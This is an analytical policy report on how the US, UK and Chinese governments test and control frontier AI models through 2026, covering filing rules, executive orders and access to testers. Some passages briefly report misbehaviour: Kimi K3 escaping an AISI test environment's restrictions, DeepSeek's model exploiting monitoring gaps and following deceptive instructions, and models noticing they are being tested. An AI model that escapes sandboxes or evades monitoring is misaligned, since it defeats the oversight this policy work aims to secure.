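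In another test, CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. They found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". They were checking the reasoning for forbidden content, whereas AISI uses this kind of evidence to tell whether a model has noticed that it is being tested.

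Companies choose whether to register for CAICT's evaluations, much as developers choose whether to work with AISI. For the 2026 round, CAICT planned to issue certificates and publish results. There is no public account of a bad rating delaying a filing.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor, is named among the main drafters of both technical documents. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang said that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If that is right, China relies on trust to manage the most dangerous capabilities, even though it has the strongest control over public launches.

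Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts for a new benchmark in July 2026. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, but this list does not mention dangerous capabilities.

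The new benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 appendix. The centre helped to draft the 2025 standard, so this is probably the same list. Automated stress tests and attempts to break the model's safeguards should make it harder to pass than a fixed set of questions. But the published plan doesn't include separate tests for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

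The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to AISI, at least in name. It is a network of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself. Some of its members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their work has included checking whether models could advise people on making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of the evaluations is sometimes unclear.

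China therefore has people who can test for at least some dangers from frontier models. But they work in bodies that cannot stop a launch, and there is no public sign that the CAC requires their tests for filing.

### Published results for 857 releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives its findings for 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases. The result was available by launch in only nine of those cases, or about one in 95 of all the models released. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

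The companies may have privately tested the 826 models counted as having no disclosure. The public cannot see the self-assessments in their filings or the results of the CAC's own tests, so a model that officials had examined for weeks could still be counted this way. The total also includes models from before the filing system existed. The companies averaged 95 releases each, so many were probably minor versions rather than frontier models.

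The count may also overstate how well the companies do on frontier risks if it treats a result about offensive language the same as one about hacking. It is good evidence that outsiders cannot check what Chinese developers test for, but weak evidence about how much they test.

In July 2026, a ChinaTalk contributor wrote that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 seemingly without close scrutiny. The contributor also thought that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, so officials may have asked questions that never became public.

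The next month, Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of an AISI test environment, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot had already published the model's weights. In October, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The CAC may have known about both problems, but the public learned of them from a foreign government's testers and an independent group.

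### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be the CAC refusing a filing because of what the model could do. A conditional acceptance would also count, for example if the CAC required a developer to block certain hacking tasks, or limit them to verified users, before releasing its chatbot. No such case was public by early December 2026.

That absence is only weak evidence against the Chinese design, because the CAC does not publish refusals and a developer has little reason to announce that officials found its model dangerous. Lawyers who guide companies through filing would be more likely to notice a change. If they reported that officials had started requesting a version of the model without its safeguards, that would be strong evidence of capability testing, because officials would not need that version to check what the public will see.

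For now, officials seem to be dealing with the most capable models outside the content checks. The Ministry of Commerce met leading developers to discuss foreign access to unreleased models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the aims are to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology. The ministry was therefore considering a model's capabilities before its release, but the restrictions under discussion would apply to foreigners, and a Chinese user could still get the same model through a service that had passed the CAC's content tests.

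## Whether the leverage lasts when a government or a company changes course

The US reporting duty applied for just under a year, from late January 2024 until Trump revoked the order that imposed it. China's filing duty is in its fourth year. British testing has continued under three prime ministers, but the White House interrupted it in autumn 2026.

### What revocation ended

Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025 without a vote in Congress, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden's policies. The Commerce Department lost its right to be told about large training runs in advance, and to know where the largest clusters were and who held the weights of the most powerful models.

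However, the government kept its testing body, the US AI Safety Institute set up under Biden, and renamed it CAISI later that year. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the renaming as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, he cited national security when he ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

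A later president could restore the reporting duty as quickly as Trump removed it, because the survey power in the Defense Production Act does not depend on Biden's order. But developers plan their models and data centres years ahead, so they have little reason to reorganise their work around a duty that may last only until the next election.

### Agreements that outlived the order

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST, the institute's parent agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. The agreements were separate from the reporting duty, so they could continue after Trump revoked it.

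Both companies could have ended their agreements in January 2025, but they renegotiated them instead. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also provide unreleased models. SecureWorld reported that the agreements now covered every major US frontier developer, although its list does not include Meta. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers had sometimes given it versions with weaker safeguards.

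The companies had their own reasons to take part. SecureWorld argues that they were helping to define what "safe AI" means for national security, which also creates demand for their security products. They may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. The day before the announcement, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. The companies almost certainly began negotiating the three agreements before that report, but they may have known about the idea before it was published.

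CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so an administration could close it or change its work without asking Congress. In 2026 White House officials forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. His removal may make it harder to recruit other people from frontier developers, who are among the few with the right experience.

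### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends sensitive government networks, then decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order invites the developers of those models to let the government examine them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them.

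An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. The White House delayed the signing by about two weeks after companies worried about overregulation, and the final text was weaker. It states that nothing in the framework creates a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system for new models.

The shorter period of 30 days allows one thorough round of testing, since AISI's fullest tests take several weeks, but leaves little time to fix any problems found. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards in 2025 took about three months.

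| | US order, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for testers |
| Models covered | Those above a published compute threshold, until officials set another test | Those that the NSA selects, using classified tests of cyber ability |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
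| What officials see | The developer's own test results | The model itself |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and the order rules out licensing |

Under the new order, officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. But they learn about the model much later than under the old one, and only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if a major developer declines, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find a problem.

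Developers have mostly cooperated so far. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with officials on that launch since before Anthropic lost its two models to the export directive. Fear of similar treatment therefore cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, but it may explain why the company accepted a list of approved customers it did not want.

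Quartz (2026) judged that the administration had gone well beyond the voluntary framework in the GPT-5.6 case, though the White House denied controlling the release. If Quartz is right, the text of an order does not reliably show how long American leverage will last, because officials can ask for more than the order allows and can just as easily stop asking.

### An unpublished framework

The administration had until 1 August to turn the order into a working procedure. On 4 August, officials went through a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the details. The administration finalised the framework that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House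 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that the US could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping the test questions secret, as AISI does, is reasonable, partly because publishing them might show foreign governments which abilities worry US officials most. But that does not justify hiding the basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result.

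The secrecy also makes the framework easier to abandon. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that skips a review has broken a promise, and they will not notice if officials lower their standards.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework's reviews cover only models whose developers keep tight control of them, which would exclude open-weight models. The government would have more to gain from an early look at an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

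### Reporting returns in other forms

Part of the reporting duty survives in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and was due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to give advance notice of training runs, as the US order did.

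California may go further, having published recommendations for mandatory safety standards in November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes these and two other proposals for emergency shutdown powers, none of which had become law.

The federal government has also started asking for information again. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further and said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

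Officials still needed information from developers after Trump abolished Biden's reporting requirement, and less than two years later his AI task force was demanding incident reports from the same companies. It is unclear what law would let the task force punish a developer that did not report. Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas Biden's order was supposed to make developers report while they were still planning a model.

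An act of Congress would be harder for a new president to undo. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed two proposals, neither of which had passed: a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft covering transparency and security testing.

### Refusals that the public cannot count

British testers had trouble getting access to models from the start. In May 2024, soon after the first reports that developers were holding back their models, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that refusing access broke the agreement made at the Bletchley summit, although the published statement contained no promise of access from any named company.

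Naming companies that withhold models would have given the UK's voluntary system a penalty, but ministers have chosen not to name them. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it receives, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

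Discretion probably helps AISI keep good relations with developers. It also lets a company refuse testing without its customers or Parliament finding out, so the public cannot know how often this happens.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to TNW, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaints of 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

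The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson said that AISI was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. At least one American developer was therefore still giving AISI access to models before release.

Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. One possible reason is the incident during an AISI test that had led the company to pause some outside cyber evaluations. Another possible reason became known three weeks later.

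### Seventeen days

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model.

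The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026) adds that Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 fits this account. The company wrote that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. OpenAI's decision to share GPT-6 Astra also fits if American testers had already finished with it. The request put British testers behind American ones but did not ban British testing, so British testers may get a model too late to affect its release.

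On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) said American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The next day the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Access was restored 17 days after the first report, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

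TNW had proposed judging whether Anthropic's refusal was an exception by checking whether the company's next frontier model reached the AI Security Institute (AISI) before release. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the next model in the line. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on those tests. The refusal therefore looks like a single case rather than a lasting policy, at least for this line of models.

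This is reassuring about Anthropic but less so about the British design, because early access returned only after the US government had dropped its objection. Sunak's plan relied on the goodwill of a few companies, and by 2026 it also relied on that of the US government, which had promised nothing at Bletchley beyond a shared interest in testing.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects this to get worse. He argues that the US government increasingly sees the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and he calls any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also thought the refusal set a worrying precedent, but noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. This gives the US government a reason to let the British see American companies' models, though that reason will weaken if CAISI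 grows.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access. For example, it could help build a British industry of private testing companies, or develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. This work would keep AISI useful if developers stopped cooperating, but would not give Britain influence over the release of a model its testers had never seen.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

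Sunak had put off legislation. Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill. By September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and Britain still had no law on frontier AI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour chair and a Labour majority, called for one in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. It praised AISI but listed ten gaps in the British system. Two concern leverage directly: the government has no legal power to obtain a model, and none to restrict or halt its use. The committee also found too few controls on models that companies use internally, no duty to provide evidence of safety before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases.

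Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December. He told the BBC that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so no single country could legislate for this. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports his main warning, that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if it cut off Britain's access to frontier models. In an interview covered by *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), he said that passing a law would not simply make the risks disappear.

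The events of September partly support him. If British law had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI while the White House was asking the company to wait, Anthropic could have satisfied both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. That would have harmed British users without helping AISI.

But Britain lost its early access to Mythos 5.1 without passing any law, so avoiding regulation had not protected that access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, reached the opposite conclusion to Reynolds. He argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth", so governments should make independent testing mandatory.

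Reynolds's warning also combines two kinds of access. AISI needs a model before release to test it, and British businesses need to be able to buy it afterwards. A duty to submit unreleased models puts both at risk if the developer or its government objects. Parliament could fill some of the other gaps the committee identified with less risk. It could require developers to report serious incidents in Britain, or let ministers suspend a British service after one, without asking any company to send an unreleased model to Britain. These measures would come too late to prevent the first harm, but a company that wanted to keep its British customers would have to take them into account.

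The committee also said that no single approach would be enough, and asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure an international convention on AI safety. It wants some powers at home now, before any such convention is agreed, whereas Reynolds thinks that using them might leave Britain worse off. Neither side can cite an example of a frontier developer leaving a country of Britain's size because of a testing law, or staying despite one.

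The government has not ruled out all legislation. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. That bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, which are in Britain and cannot easily avoid its laws. Narayan advised the developers, most of which are abroad, not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

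### Why China's filing rules have lasted

China's Interim Measures are still in force. Since August 2023 the CAC has kept the duty to file, added detailed technical standards and formalised more of its practice.

China's filing rules may have lasted partly because China has had the same leader since 2023, while the United States has changed presidents once and Britain has changed prime ministers twice. Seven agencies also issued the Measures jointly, drawing on existing cybersecurity and data laws, so the rules did not depend on one leader's order. But Chinese officials could still have amended or repealed them, and legal form alone does not explain why they didn't.

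The Chinese leadership's interest in controlling public speech probably matters more. Biden's order depended on concern about dangers that the next president saw differently. China's filing system serves a purpose that long predates chatbots and becomes more important as more people use them. Officials would still want to know what a chatbot says about Tiananmen Square even if they doubted that AI could ever escape human control.

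China's rules have been easier for companies to comply with than the first draft suggested. City subsidies for successful filings give companies and local officials a reason to support the system. Developers that have already completed the process may also not want new competitors to be excused from it, although there is little public evidence of this.

Anthropic apparently stopped cooperating over Mythos 5.1. A Chinese company that did the same would risk its public-facing service at home, so the leverage lasts as long as the company wants Chinese consumers.

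### Has China relaxed its enforcement?

Filing may have sped up because officials lowered their standards, or because companies learned what to submit and officials learned how to process it. The published pass marks have not changed, but most of them moved into an appendix in 2025, which may give officials more flexibility.

The CAC's 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI, the police inspections of filed services and Apple's wait for approval suggest that officials are still enforcing the rules. But they give little evidence of how strictly officials examine a frontier model.

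China has faced considerable pressure to relax its filing requirement. Its leaders want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 they could have exempted the leading developers from filing. Instead, they shortened the wait but kept the power to delay a company.

Much of China's filing procedure depends on unpublished practice, so the CAC could relax it without amending the Interim Measures. Provincial officials could ask fewer questions or accept weaker answers, and the only public sign might be a longer list of accepted services.
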